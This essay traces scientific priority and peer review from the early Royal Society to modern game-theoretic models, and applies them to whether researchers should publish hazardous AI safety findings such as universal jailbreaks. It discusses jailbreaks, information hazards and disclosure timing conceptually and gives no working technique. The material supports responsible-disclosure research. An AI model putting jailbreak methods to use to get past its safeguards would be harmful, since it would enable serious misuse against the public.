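# Priority, peer review and AI safety findings that are dangerous to publish

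## What did the Royal Society reward, and how did peer review join it?

In science, priority is recognition as the first person to make a finding. Most fields follow the priority rule, a convention that gives all or nearly all of the credit to whoever discloses a result first, even if a rival reaches it only a month later. Peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal publishes it, is the usual way to settle the separate question of whether the result is sound. Popular accounts trace both customs to the Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, and to the journal its secretary started in 1665.

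Some findings about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) fit these customs badly, because disclosing them puts people at risk. Companies that build AI models add safeguards, which are training and filters that make a model refuse requests for help with, say, a weapon. A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets the model to help anyway, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. Suppose a doctoral student finds a universal jailbreak. She would ordinarily claim it by posting a preprint, a paper put online before peer review. The preprint would carry her name and the date, but everyone who read it would learn the technique while the models it works on were still in use. If she waits, another team may find the same jailbreak, post it first and take the credit. If she tells only the company, it can repair its model, but nobody in her field will know what she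 did.

How hard this choice has to be depends on what priority requires. In the 1660s it did not require publication, because the Royal Society based priority on a dated record. Open publication became the basis for priority only later, and systematic refereeing began more than a century and a half after the journal did.

### Claiming a discovery without revealing it

Before scientific journals, a discoverer who feared rivals could rush into print or keep quiet. Galileo Galilei did both in 1610. On 13 March he published *Sidereus Nuncius*, his first report of what he had seen through the telescope, eleven days after finishing the observations for it. Cabinet's *Sidereus Nuncius, 1610*, an Oxford teaching page, attributes the haste to his concern for priority. He did have competition, since the Englishman Thomas Harriot had drawn the Moon through a telescope the previous August.

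In July Galileo saw what looked like a small companion on either side of Saturn. This time he was not ready to publish. According to MathPages, a website on mathematics and its history, he sent the astronomer Johannes Kepler and others a jumble of 37 letters, "smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras", and told them it was a coded description of his latest discovery. Unscrambled, the letters spell *Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi*, which the astronomy site Astronoo translates as "I have observed that the highest planet (Saturn) is triple."

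Anyone who has the sentence can check in a minute that its letters match the jumble, but someone who has only the jumble faces an enormous number of possible arrangements. Kepler therefore had evidence from the day the letter arrived that Galileo had something definite to claim, and he could test it as soon as Galileo gave him the solution. Italian Journal's *Men Who “See” Stars* recounts that on 30 July Galileo did describe the triple Saturn in plain words to Belisario Vinta, the secretary of his patron, the Grand Duke of Tuscany.

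Galileo used an anagram again that December for the phases of Venus. Rutgers University's *Galileo Galilei's Anagram* says he wanted more time to observe and knew that anyone else with a telescope might make the discovery first. The Venus anagram was itself a readable Latin sentence, with two letters left over. If one set of letters can make two sensible sentences, a clever claimant might fit an old anagram to a later discovery. Neither anagram gave Kepler a way to judge whether the hidden claim was true.

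### A register before a journal

The Royal Society could establish priority better than a scrambled sentence could, because it met every week and kept records. Fellows devised and watched experiments at these meetings and discussed reports from members and outsiders. The Society then copied the more important papers into a series of register books. Mills, one of the Society's archivists, explains in *Register Books*, a guide to the series, that the purpose was to establish precedence for a discovery or idea. The series has 21 volumes and runs from 1661, four years before the journal began, to 1739. It includes a version of *De motu corporum*, the 1684 paper that Isaac Newton later expanded into the *Principia*. The Royal Society's catalogue dates the papers by the day the Society received them, and gives the date of writing only where somebody noted it.

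Robert Boyle, the chemist, recommended by letter that the Society note the time at which anyone first mentioned an observation or experiment. Henry Oldenburg, its secretary, replied on 24 November 1664 that the Society had always intended this and, he thought, already did it. Mabe, in *Henry Oldenburg & the Invention of Journal Publishing*, quotes his resolve to be careful in "registring as well the person and time of any new matter" as the matter itself, so that the honour of the invention would be safe for all posterity. On 3 December Oldenburg added that ingenious men would be readier to share their discoveries, "as farre as they may", if they were sure of getting their due. This is an early version of the modern theory of why priority makes people share, though "as farre as they may" seems to leave a discoverer some room to hold things back.

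Michael Mabe, who headed a trade association of scientific publishers, treats these letters as steps towards the launch of the journal. The historians Moxham and Fyfe (2017), in *The Royal Society and the prehistory of peer review, 1665-1965*, object that the letters are about the Society and its manuscript records, and that the journal did not yet exist. A later exchange, which Mabe also quotes, supports the historians. On 27 August 1665 Boyle reported that some people in Oxford feared claims and disputes if word of their experiments got out before Oldenburg had registered them with the date. Oldenburg had by then been publishing a journal for more than five months, but when he replied two days later that the worry was not groundless, he still offered to register whatever they sent him.

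The council was also willing to have a secret examined. In January 1665 Robert Hooke, who ran the Society's experiments, offered the council his method for finding longitude at sea. The council told him to choose people he trusted with the secret and test the method in front of them. It would take out a patent for him once it was satisfied that the invention worked. In March Hooke announced that he would give the secret to the president.

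Most registered papers were not secret, since somebody had usually read them aloud to a room of fellows. The Society also didn't always keep the books carefully. It lost the second volume and began an incomplete replacement before Hans Sloane restored the original in 1703. It set aside a tenth volume for papers missing from the sequence but never filled it, so no registered papers survive for 1708 to 1719.

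### Oldenburg's journal

The first issue of *Philosophical Transactions* is dated 6 March 1665. Oldenburg owned and edited it, and hoped it would provide part of his income. Moxham (2016), in *Authors, Editors and Newsmongers*, shows that it grew out of a failed plan for a handwritten newsletter on politics and learning, which would have cost subscribers eight to ten pounds a year. Too few people wanted the newsletter, but more than 300 would pay ten or eleven shillings a year for a printed periodical about natural philosophy, as science was then called.

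The early *Philosophical Transactions* was closer to a news magazine than to a modern research journal. About half of the first issue came from French reports and activity, and Oldenburg lifted two items straight from the *Journal des Sçavans*, a Paris weekly that had started two months earlier. He printed extracts from letters, notices of books, lists of questions for travellers, suggestions for experiments nobody had done yet, and some hearsay. Baldwin (2024) notes in *Peer review* that Oldenburg shaped the journal so visibly that people sometimes called him its author.

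The Society did not use the Philosophical Transactions to record its own business. Moxham found that 62 of the 118 substantive articles in the first volume do not appear in the Society's minutes. When a paper was both read at a meeting and printed, it could take months to reach print. Edmund King read his observations on ants to a meeting in September 1666. The Society entered them in its register, and Oldenburg printed them about six months after the reading.

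Print did have some bearing on priority. In the summer of 1667, while Oldenburg was in the Tower of London on suspicion of passing information to the Dutch, unknown people published an issue of the *Transactions* that appeared to endorse a French claim to the first human blood transfusion. After his release, he used the journal to repudiate it. A ledger in London was probably not much use against a rival in Paris who had never seen it, and a printed page had obvious advantages in such a dispute. The page publicized the claim, but other records could establish its date.

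The belief that peer review began in 1665 rests largely on an order that the Society's council made on 1 March of that year. Some council members were to look over the *Transactions* before the council licensed it for printing. Mabe calls this the "introduction of peer review", but Moxham and Fyfe think it was not peer review at all. Licensing was part of state censorship, meant to keep sedition and heresy out of print. In practice the Society did it casually, often on the word of whoever was in the chair. Moxham and Fyfe found only one recorded case of a work failing to get a licence, a treatise on bees from 1679, and no clear case of the council rejecting an article meant for the *Transactions*.

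### How referees came in

The *Transactions* was not officially the Society's publication for its first 87 years. In 1751 John Hill, a botanist who had failed to become a fellow, published a mocking review of weak papers going back to 1665. One of them described catching waterfowl by wading up to the neck with a clay pot over one's head. The satire embarrassed the Society because readers assumed that it had approved whatever the journal printed. In response, the Society took over the journal's finances and editing in January 1752, and its council members began to sit as a Committee of Papers.

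The committee decided which of the papers read at meetings should be printed. Its members, 21 at most, met about every six weeks, worked from abstracts and voted by secret ballot. The rules forbade discussion, so that no single person could sway the rest. Selection was fairly lenient, and in the decades around 1800 some 65 per cent of the papers read at meetings later appeared in the *Transactions*. The Society did not guarantee the papers it printed, and from 1752 until 1957 it included a notice at the front of every part saying that it never gave an opinion, as a body, on any subject, and that responsibility for "the certainty of the facts" lay with the authors.

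A committee member who felt he didn't know enough about a subject could call in any fellow who did. Moxham and Fyfe find this power in the statutes of 1752, while Ferlier, in *Referee Reports*, the Society's own guide to the archive, dates the same wording to 1831. The minutes record only five such referrals between 1780 and 1815, though fellows may well have given spoken advice that nobody wrote down. The word "referee" seems to come from the Geological Society. Its *On the origin of peer review* (2018) credits the word to the society's first president, George Bellas Greenough, in 1817, and finds third parties acting as referees from the following year.

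Written reports became the Royal Society's regular practice in 1832. Two of its fellows, the mathematician Charles Babbage and the physician Augustus Bozzi Granville, attacked its management in print in 1830, and Granville pointed out that 21 men could not judge papers in every branch of an increasingly specialised science. The first report the Society published was by William Whewell and John Lubbock, on George Airy's paper about a slow irregularity in the motions of the Earth and Venus. The Royal Society's *Referees' reports*, a catalogue of the earliest volume, dates their report to 12 January 1832. That November the president announced that the *Transactions* would accept a paper only after one or more council members had reported in writing on its "fitness".

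"Fitness" was a vague standard, and at first referees were unsure what the Society wanted from them. Their reports ranged from a single sentence to twenty pages, and while some offered criticism, others only made a recommendation. Those who favoured a paper tended to praise its scope, originality and significance. The plan had been for referees to agree on a joint report, which the Society would make public if it was favourable. But referees disagreed with one another, and politeness meant that only glowing reports were ever published. Within a year the Society stopped requiring joint or public reports, and from then on referees wrote separately and in confidence.

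By 1894 the Society was asking, in a letter of guidance, whether a paper meant for the *Transactions* marked "a distinct step in the advancement of Natural Knowledge", whether the author could shorten it or leave out anything unnecessary or likely to give offence, and whether the journal could save money by printing fewer illustrations. These questions are about prestige and cost at least as much as about truth, and Moxham and Fyfe conclude that the Society's referees and committees only occasionally considered whether research was reliable.

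In 1845 referees turned down a paper by John Waterston that anticipated James Clerk Maxwell's later work on the kinetic theory of gases, which explains heat and pressure by the motion of molecules. The manuscript stayed in the archive until Lord Rayleigh, then the Society's secretary, had the *Transactions* print it in 1892. The archive's dated record had preserved the evidence of Waterston's priority for 47 years, but it did him little good until somebody read it.

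Refereeing could also continue without publication. Ferlier reports that during the Second World War, the Society classed certain papers as confidential because they might be useful to the enemy. It planned to publish them after the war, and until then government departments that needed copies could have a limited number. Referees still wrote their reports. A paper on how ultrasound travels through gases drew a remarkable amount of correspondence, even though its author certified that it contained nothing of use to the enemy.

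Outside the learned societies, most editors worked without referees until well into the twentieth century. They relied on their own judgement and the advice of trusted acquaintances, which let them publish faster. The weekly *Nature* made refereeing standard only after David Davies became its editor in 1973, when the term "peer review" was still new in academia. By 1989, when two chemists announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature, Davies's successor John Maddox was presenting peer review as an essential check before research was announced.

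### Four jobs in one journal

Publishers now commonly say that a journal does four jobs. Registration establishes who had a finding and when. Certification is a judgement by competent others that the finding is sound. Dissemination brings it to readers, and archiving keeps a lasting copy. Mabe includes all four in Oldenburg's conception of the journal, and in 2015 Paul Nurse, then president of the Royal Society, traced them to the *Transactions* of 1665.

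*A History of Scientific Journals* (Fyfe, Moxham and colleagues, 2022) calls this an origin myth. Oldenburg's periodical did disseminate findings, but discoverers registered them elsewhere, nobody reviewed papers for scientific merit before he printed them, and the *Transactions* took a long time to become part of the permanent record of science. Boyle did hope for permanence early on, writing in 1665 that he was glad to have some of his pieces preserved in a collection likely to last. But the four jobs came together piecemeal over some three centuries, and certification by referees, now treated as the hallmark of a scientific journal, was the last to become general.

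Priority therefore attached first to a dated record, and only later to open publication. The jobs are easy to confuse today because publishing in a journal does all of them at once, and for most findings there is no reason to separate them. The student with the universal jailbreak has a reason, because nearly all of the danger in her finding comes from dissemination, while she needs registration for her career, and certification if anyone is to believe her. Separating the jobs would not remove the risk entirely, since a referee may have to see the technique to judge it, and archives can leak.

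## Why does credit for being first make researchers publish early and in full?

The student who has found a universal jailbreak could in principle establish the date of her discovery without publishing it, as fellows of the Royal Society once did. Modern researchers rarely do this, because their colleagues give them little credit for anything but published results. The sociologist Merton (1942) gave the classic account of this arrangement in *The Normative Structure of Science*, where he tried to write down the unwritten rules that scientists hold each other to. One rule, which he called "communism" in the sense of common ownership, is that findings belong to the scientific community and the discoverer keeps only a claim to recognition and esteem.

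Scientists fight hard over priority because recognition is the only property they have in their discoveries. Since recognition depends on publication, a scientist has to give the rest of her discovery away to get it. Merton calls secrecy "the antithesis" of the norm of sharing findings. His example is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. Merton says scientists admire Cavendish's talent and perhaps his modesty, but he thinks the modesty "seriously misplaced" and says scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when there is no ulterior motive. Cavendish, though, didn't withhold his work for fear of what readers might do with it. Physicists had faced that problem shortly before Merton wrote, in 1939, when they disagreed over whether to withhold results on nuclear fission.

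Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, cites surveys in which more than 90 per cent of scientists recognised the norm of sharing their work, and says that most of them consistently follow it. It is less clear why they follow it, since sharing helps their competitors.

### Secrecy before a discovery, disclosure after it

Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, argues that the priority rule gives scientists a strong reason not to share their work before a discovery. Rival teams would reach a common goal sooner if they pooled what they knew, but a team that shares its data or a half-worked idea makes a rival more likely to get there first and take all the credit. The team does best by keeping everything to itself until it has made the discovery, and then publishing at once. In a passage Heesen quotes, Strevens writes that the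 interests of society and the scientist are "in complete alignment after discovery" and appear "diametrically opposed" before it.

Heesen reads this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each scientist does better by holding back, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone shared. Strevens allows that nobody may ever complete the project. Sharing makes success more likely, which increases the total credit available. Scientists should therefore be willing to sign a contract that binds them all to share, and Strevens thinks the norm of sharing works like such a contract.

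For a hazardous finding such as the student's jailbreak, the problem arises after the discovery, at the stage Strevens regards as solved. The priority rule then pushes her to publish at once, whether or not sharing the finding does any good.

Heesen disagrees with Strevens about the period before the discovery. Many large discoveries consist of smaller ones that a researcher can publish separately for some credit. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory of the laser before anyone had built one. They got credit for it, but they seem to have lost the race to build one partly because their paper spurred on other teams. Whether publishing an early step is worth that risk depends on how much credit the step earns and how quickly rivals can use it.

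### A race with two steps

Heesen models this as a game. In the simplest version, two researchers compete on a project with two steps, which they must complete in order. When one of them finishes the first step, she can publish it or hide it. If she publishes, she gets the credit for that step, but her rival learns the solution and they both start the second step at the same time. If she hides it, she can start the second step while her rival is still working on the first. Whoever finishes the second step publishes everything she has and gets the credit for any steps not yet claimed.

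In Heesen's game, the time each step takes is random. Heesen writes λ_ij for the speed at which researcher i works on step j, so her average time for the step is 1/λ_ij. If two people are working at speeds of 3 and 1, the faster one finishes first three times out of four. The time already spent on a step doesn't change the odds from then on. This is a simplification, but Heesen cites studies in which the output of inventors and scientists fits the pattern quite well. The game has no ties and no prize for coming second, which matches the French scientist François Arago's remark that priority may depend "on weeks, on days, on hours, on minutes".

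In Heesen's first example, a project has two steps, each worth 16 units of credit, and Researcher 1 works three times as fast as Researcher 2 on both. Suppose Researcher 1 has just finished the first step and expects her rival to publish when he finishes it. If she publishes, she gets 16 units and a three-in-four chance of another 16, which averages 28. If she hides the result, she has a three-in-four chance of finishing the whole project before her rival finishes step one, and earning all 32. Otherwise he catches up, publishes and takes the first 16, leaving her a three-in-four chance of the last 16. Hiding averages 27, so she should publish.

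The table gives each researcher's average credit over the whole game, with Researcher 1's first.

| | Researcher 2 publishes | Researcher 2 hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Researcher 1 publishes** | 24, 8 | 26.25, 5.75 |
| **Researcher 1 hides** | 23.25, 8.75 | 27, 5 |

The slower researcher earns more by publishing, whatever his rival does. The faster one would like them both to hide, because she would then average 27, but she can't count on that. If he publishes, she gets 24 for publishing and 23.25 for hiding. Both therefore publish, and this is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither would gain by switching alone.

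In the second example, the two researchers are equally fast, but the second step takes a third as long as the first. Each step is still worth 16. A researcher who publishes step one averages 24, which is 16 for that step plus an even chance of 16 more. If she hides it, she has a three-in-four chance of finishing both steps while her rival is still on the first, and she averages 26.

| | Researcher 2 publishes | Researcher 2 hides |
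|---|---|---|
| **Researcher 1 publishes** | 16, 16 | 15, 17 |
| **Researcher 1 hides** | 17, 15 | 16, 16 |

Here each researcher gains one unit by hiding, whatever the other does, so both hide. Each then averages 16 units, the same as if both had published, but the project takes longer because neither can build on the other's first step.

Heesen's general condition for sharing is that, for every researcher i and for every earlier step j and later step j',

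c_j·λ_ij ≥ c_j'·λ_ij'

where c_j is the credit for step j. Multiplying credit by speed gives credit per unit of expected working time. The condition therefore requires an earlier step to pay at least as well for the time it takes as any later one. In the first example both steps pay Researcher 1 at a rate of 48 and Researcher 2 at a rate of 16, which satisfies the condition exactly. In the second, the first step pays 16 and the second pays 48. Heesen proves that when the condition holds, researchers who care only about credit will publish every step as soon as they finish it, however many researchers and steps there are.

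Researchers may still share when the condition is not fully met. In a technical companion, *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (2017), Heesen shows that Researcher 1 does at least as well by publishing the first step whenever c₁λ₂₁/c₂λ₂₂ ≥ λ₁₂/(λ₁₂ + λ₂₂). For two equally fast researchers and two equally valuable steps, this means that the second step can be up to twice as quick as the first before hiding becomes the better choice. The faster researcher has more reason to hide, because she is more likely to finish the second step first. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2014) had already studied essentially the same game. In one case it covers, the second step takes twice as long as the first, and hiding is the better choice only if the second is worth more than four times as much. If the last step earns all the credit, every researcher hides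 their intermediate results.

A multi-step attack on an AI model probably looks more like the second table. Suppose the first step is to find a general weakness in how models apply their safeguards, and the second is to turn it into a universal jailbreak and demonstrate it on several companies' products. The first step might take months and the second only days, while the demonstration is likely to get most of the attention. Both give researchers a reason to hide the weakness until the attack is complete. The first table would be a better guide if the field gave generous credit for describing the weakness alone.

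Neither table has a good outcome for the people at risk. Researchers who hide the weakness publish the complete attack as soon as they have it, and the companies may get no warning. If researchers publish the weakness early, defenders hear about it sooner, but attackers can start on the second step too. The players in Heesen's game have no way to tell a company in confidence. They also can't claim priority without revealing the finding, as Galileo did with his anagram, because a researcher who hasn't published has no claim in the game. Heesen does mention the anagram, as evidence that scientists cared about priority before they had a norm of sharing.

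### The price of waiting

The researchers in Heesen's model always publish the last step immediately. The same mathematics gives a rough estimate of what someone with a hazardous finding would lose by waiting to publish.

Suppose that rivals are working on the problem, and that together they rediscover and publish the result at a steady rate λ. Divide the waiting time T into n short slices. The chance that a rival publishes in any one slice is about λT/n, so the chance that nobody publishes in any of them is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT). Under a strict priority rule, the finder keeps all the credit if nobody else has published by time T, and gets none if somebody has. By waiting she therefore loses, on average, a share of the credit equal to

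1 − e^(−λT)

If rediscovery takes two years on average, λ is one half per year, and waiting 90 days reduces her credit by about 12 per cent. If it takes six months on average, the same wait reduces her credit by about 39 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, since they depend entirely on a guess about how soon rivals would succeed. In a crowded field, rediscovery can come quickly even if each team is slow, because the teams' rates add up. If ten independent teams would each take five years on average, the first rediscovery will take about six months on average.

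The steady rate is also a simplification. Many people are likely to start looking for jailbreaks in the weeks after a company releases a new model, so a researcher who delays publication then could be more likely to lose priority than one who delays later. A rumour that a universal jailbreak exists would probably also raise the rate, since rivals would know the search was worth their time.

### What scooped researchers lose

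The formula assumes that the runner-up gets nothing. Scientists call losing such a race being "scooped", and the economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much scooped researchers lose. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers deposit a structure there at about the time they submit a paper on it, and the archive keeps it confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams had independently deposited the same or a very similar structure before either became public. They counted the first team to have its structure released as the winner.

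In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine's structure was deposited a week before Leiden's, and the archive released it two months earlier. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations over five years. The Leiden paper, on an essentially identical structure, appeared in a more specialised journal and received 39.

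Across all the races, the scooped papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners and were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The loser still received 44 per cent of the pair's combined citations. Later work by scooped scientists received 20 per cent fewer citations overall, with a larger gap for novices (34 per cent) than for veterans (16 per cent). Hill and Stein could not assign the winners at random, but they found the outcomes hard to predict from the teams' reputation or experience.

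If citations are a fair measure of credit, researchers lose much less by waiting. With a citation penalty of 21 per cent for being scooped, a researcher who waits 90 days loses about 2 per cent of the expected credit if rediscovery takes two years on average, and about 8 per cent if it takes six months. But researchers act on what they expect to lose. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average estimated a 27 per cent chance of being scooped between submission and publication, while the archive's records suggest about 3 per cent. They also expected a citation penalty of 59 per cent. At that penalty, the expected loss from waiting 90 days would be about 7 per cent if rediscovery takes two years and 23 per cent if it takes six months.

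The penalty for being scooped may be larger for a jailbreak than the main study measured. The scooped teams in that study had finished their work, and most had probably submitted a paper. Top journals rarely, if ever, accepted a paper whose authors had been scooped before submitting it, and a student who withholds a jailbreak for three months is closer to that position. She may also have trouble demonstrating the jailbreak once a company has blocked it.

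A researcher who is not the first to publish would also have trouble proving that she had found the result independently. Hill and Stein draw on the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David, who argued that credit goes so heavily to the winner because the runner-up cannot show that she would have succeeded without reading the winner's paper. Confidential deposits in the Protein Data Bank partly solve this problem because they show that the losing team had a structure before the winning team's became public. Even with this dated record, losing teams still get less credit.

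Most of the penalty for being scooped seems to come from journal editors and reviewers. When Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal, the difference in citations fell to 4 per cent. Some journals now consider papers for a limited time after a rival has scooped them. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulated competing scientists and found that rewarding priority led them towards smaller samples and less reliable research. Higher rewards for second reports weakened the effect. With the same reform, researchers would also lose less if they held back a hazardous finding and someone else published it first.

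### Danger earns credit

Heesen's model and the waiting formula both count researchers' payoffs only in credit. A researcher who finds a jailbreak receives credit c if she publishes it today and an average of c·e^(−λT) if she waits. Neither amount depends on H, the harm that people would suffer if she published before companies had a fix, so a researcher who cares only about credit will publish today even if H is enormous.

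Delaying publication protects the public only if no rival publishes in the meantime. The chance of that is e^(−λT), where λ is the rate of rediscovery and T is the length of the delay. If rediscovery takes six months on average and a fix takes 90 days, waiting for the fix would prevent at least 61 per cent of the expected harm, but the finder would lose 39 per cent of her credit on average. This estimate leaves out attackers who find the jailbreak themselves and whatever people would gain from an early warning. Under the priority rule, nobody compensates the finder for the harm she prevents.

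Credit also influences what people look for. A jailbreak that opens many models to very dangerous requests is more impressive than one that gets a single chatbot to swear, and it will usually bring its finder more attention. If severity attracts four times as many equally capable rivals, the average time to rediscovery falls from two years to six months, and the share of the credit the finder can expect to lose by waiting 90 days rises from 12 to 39 per cent. She therefore loses more by waiting when the finding is severe, which is when the public most needs her to wait.

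There is good evidence that credit affects researchers' choice of topic, although it comes from work on protein structures. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model researchers who first decide how much to invest in a project and then how long to work on it. Extra time improves the work but gives rivals more chance to publish first. The model predicts that the most promising projects attract the most competition, and that researchers therefore rush them. To test this, Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential by predicting its citations from facts researchers knew before they began, such as which organism the protein came from. They measured quality separately, mainly by how well the finished structure fitted the experimental data.

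Hill and Stein compared protein structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were over 60 per cent more likely to be in a priority race. Researchers finished them more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Promising proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, which have public funding to map a wide variety of proteins and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. Quality fell with potential in these groups too, but much less steeply. By this comparison, competition accounts for a drop of about 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein regard as a conservative estimate.

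A survey experiment covering several fields randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project sounded. Researchers who thought they were in a close race said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks. Researchers rushing to publish a jailbreak might not test which other companies' models it works on, and so might not know which companies to warn.

Potential in these studies means likely citations, not danger, and the low-quality protein structures hurt nobody. Later teams restored most of the lost quality by solving the structures again, at a typical cost of $120,000 each, but there is no similar remedy for publishing a jailbreak too soon.

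### Where the credit motive gives out

Heesen assumes only that real scientists respond somewhat to credit, not that they maximise it. He shows that they could arrive at sharing by trial and error, without working out the equilibrium. Researchers occasionally try the other strategy and keep it if it brings them more credit. When earlier steps bring enough credit, nearly all researchers end up publishing nearly all the time.

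Some researchers have other motives and will give up credit to avoid hurting anyone. Heesen leaves such motives out because they vary from one scientist to another, while all scientists who want a career have an interest in credit. That is reasonable for explaining a general custom. But even if most researchers would hold back a hazardous finding, one in twenty who cares mainly about credit may be enough to make it public. The structural genomics groups offer more hopeful evidence. They spent longer on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, while other researchers did the opposite, which suggests that working for an employer with a different mission can weaken the incentive to publish first.

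Credit also explains why researchers publish early better than it explains why they publish in full. Strevens objects to Heesen that if credit were the only motive, scientists would share what journals usually print but keep back raw data and the details of their methods. Heesen replies that they often do, since surveys show much less sharing of material too minor or too detailed to publish by itself. The history of the Protein Data Bank supports him. Crystallographers had good reason to announce a structure first, but for years many were reluctant to share the underlying data because competitors could use it. The archive tried direct appeals and even prize draws. The holdouts largely began to deposit their data after the early 1990s, when most journals started refusing papers on structures that the authors had not deposited. The journals obtained full disclosure by making it a condition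 of credit, and they could set a different condition for papers on jailbreaks.

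## Which AI safety findings are dangerous to publish, and when does publishing still protect people?

A journal that set its own conditions for jailbreak papers would have to decide which findings, and which parts of each finding, those conditions covered. The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". His examples range from bomb designs to spoilers, so the term covers far more than a journal would need to worry about. Here, the narrower term "hazardous finding" means a true result whose disclosure could help someone cause serious harm.

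Bostrom also separates hazards by the form the information takes. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, because the details themselves are dangerous. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a well-prepared person can work them out. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. People who want to do harm have many methods to choose from, and a warning about the most promising one saves them from having to search for it. Clumsily trying to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it, since an adversary who notices may conclude that the idea is valuable.

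### From jailbreaks to harmless results

Some jailbreaks are much more dangerous than others. A narrow one might get a model to answer one kind of question it should refuse, perhaps with information anyone could look up. A universal jailbreak for a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon is among the most hazardous findings in the field. The same technique also becomes more dangerous as the models it works on become more capable.

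Other researchers test whether a model can help with weapons by asking it questions and having experts judge how useful the answers would be. Governments need to know the overall result, but the answers may stay dangerous for much longer than a jailbreak, which a company can block, because nobody can take back instructions once they are published.

AI models also find flaws in ordinary software, such as web browsers. Attackers can exploit these flaws until the software's maker fixes them. But human researchers have reported similar flaws for decades, and the computer security field has customs for handling them.

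Most AI safety results are much less hazardous than this. For example, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models' scores on ability tests explain only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resist jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Developers can learn from this that smarter models will not automatically be safer, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use it.

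### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) give the most careful framework for the harder cases in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They ask whether a publication would help people trying to cause harm more than people trying to prevent it. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so their answer is only one factor in deciding whether to publish.

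An attacker gains little from a paper if he would have found the same thing himself or heard it from other attackers, or if he lacks the understanding, skills or equipment to use it. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to use the finding but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what the researcher releases. A new insight is most useful to skilled attackers who came close to finding it, while finished code also helps people who could never have written it.

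Defenders gain if they learn something new from the paper, and if it prompts more people to look for a solution. They gain much less if no good solution exists, or if putting one in place would mean persuading millions of people to change their locks or their habits.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Researchers often argue instead that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same result, which Shevlane and Dafoe think they should disregard. Their advice is particularly relevant under the priority rule, because in a close race every team can truthfully say that a rival is about to publish.

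Whether *attackers* would soon find the flaw anyway is a different matter, and a rough calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose that attackers, like the rival researchers earlier, discover a jailbreak at a steady rate, here called μ. By day s, the chance that they have it is 1 − e^(−μs). Adding this up over the T days that a company needs for a fix gives the average number of days on which attackers have a working recipe:

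T − (1 − e^(−μT))/μ

If the finder publishes the recipe at once, attackers have it for all T days. The table compares immediate publication with private reporting followed by a 30-day fix. It also covers the case where publicity makes the company fix the problem faster.

| | Attackers would need 180 days on average | Attackers would need 10 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| **Report privately, fix in 30 days** | 2.4 days | 20.5 days |
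| **Publish recipe, fix in 30 days** | 30 days | 30 days |
| **Publish recipe, fix in 10 days** | 10 days | 10 days |

These numbers are only illustrative, and a single day may be enough for a determined attacker. Still, publishing the full recipe is better only when attackers are close to finding it themselves and publicity speeds up the fix a lot. If a company would act just as fast after a private report, publishing the recipe has no advantage. The table leaves out the value of a public warning, but a warning doesn't need to include the recipe.

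### Software patches and door locks

AI researchers took much of their thinking about disclosure from computer security. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It then released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software. Two master's students at Brown University soon built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could do the same. OpenAI released the largest version that November.

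Critics of OpenAI also borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these arguments work for software because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users' computers may install it automatically.

Mechanical locks lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Publishing nuclear research favors attackers even more, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

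Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI will often be more like the locks, because it exploits the way people live. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploits people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no company can patch. They tentatively conclude that publication reduces security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

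But their main examples are new abilities, like imitating a voice, while the student has found a way past one company's safeguards. That company is an obvious one to warn, and it may be able to fix the problem. How well the software analogy fits her case depends on where the model runs.

Most people use the leading models over the internet, on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can change a hosted model's safeguards for every user at once. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Both have reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. A company can also withdraw a hosted model completely. In June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic disabled it for everyone to comply with a US government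 order to stop foreign nationals from using it.

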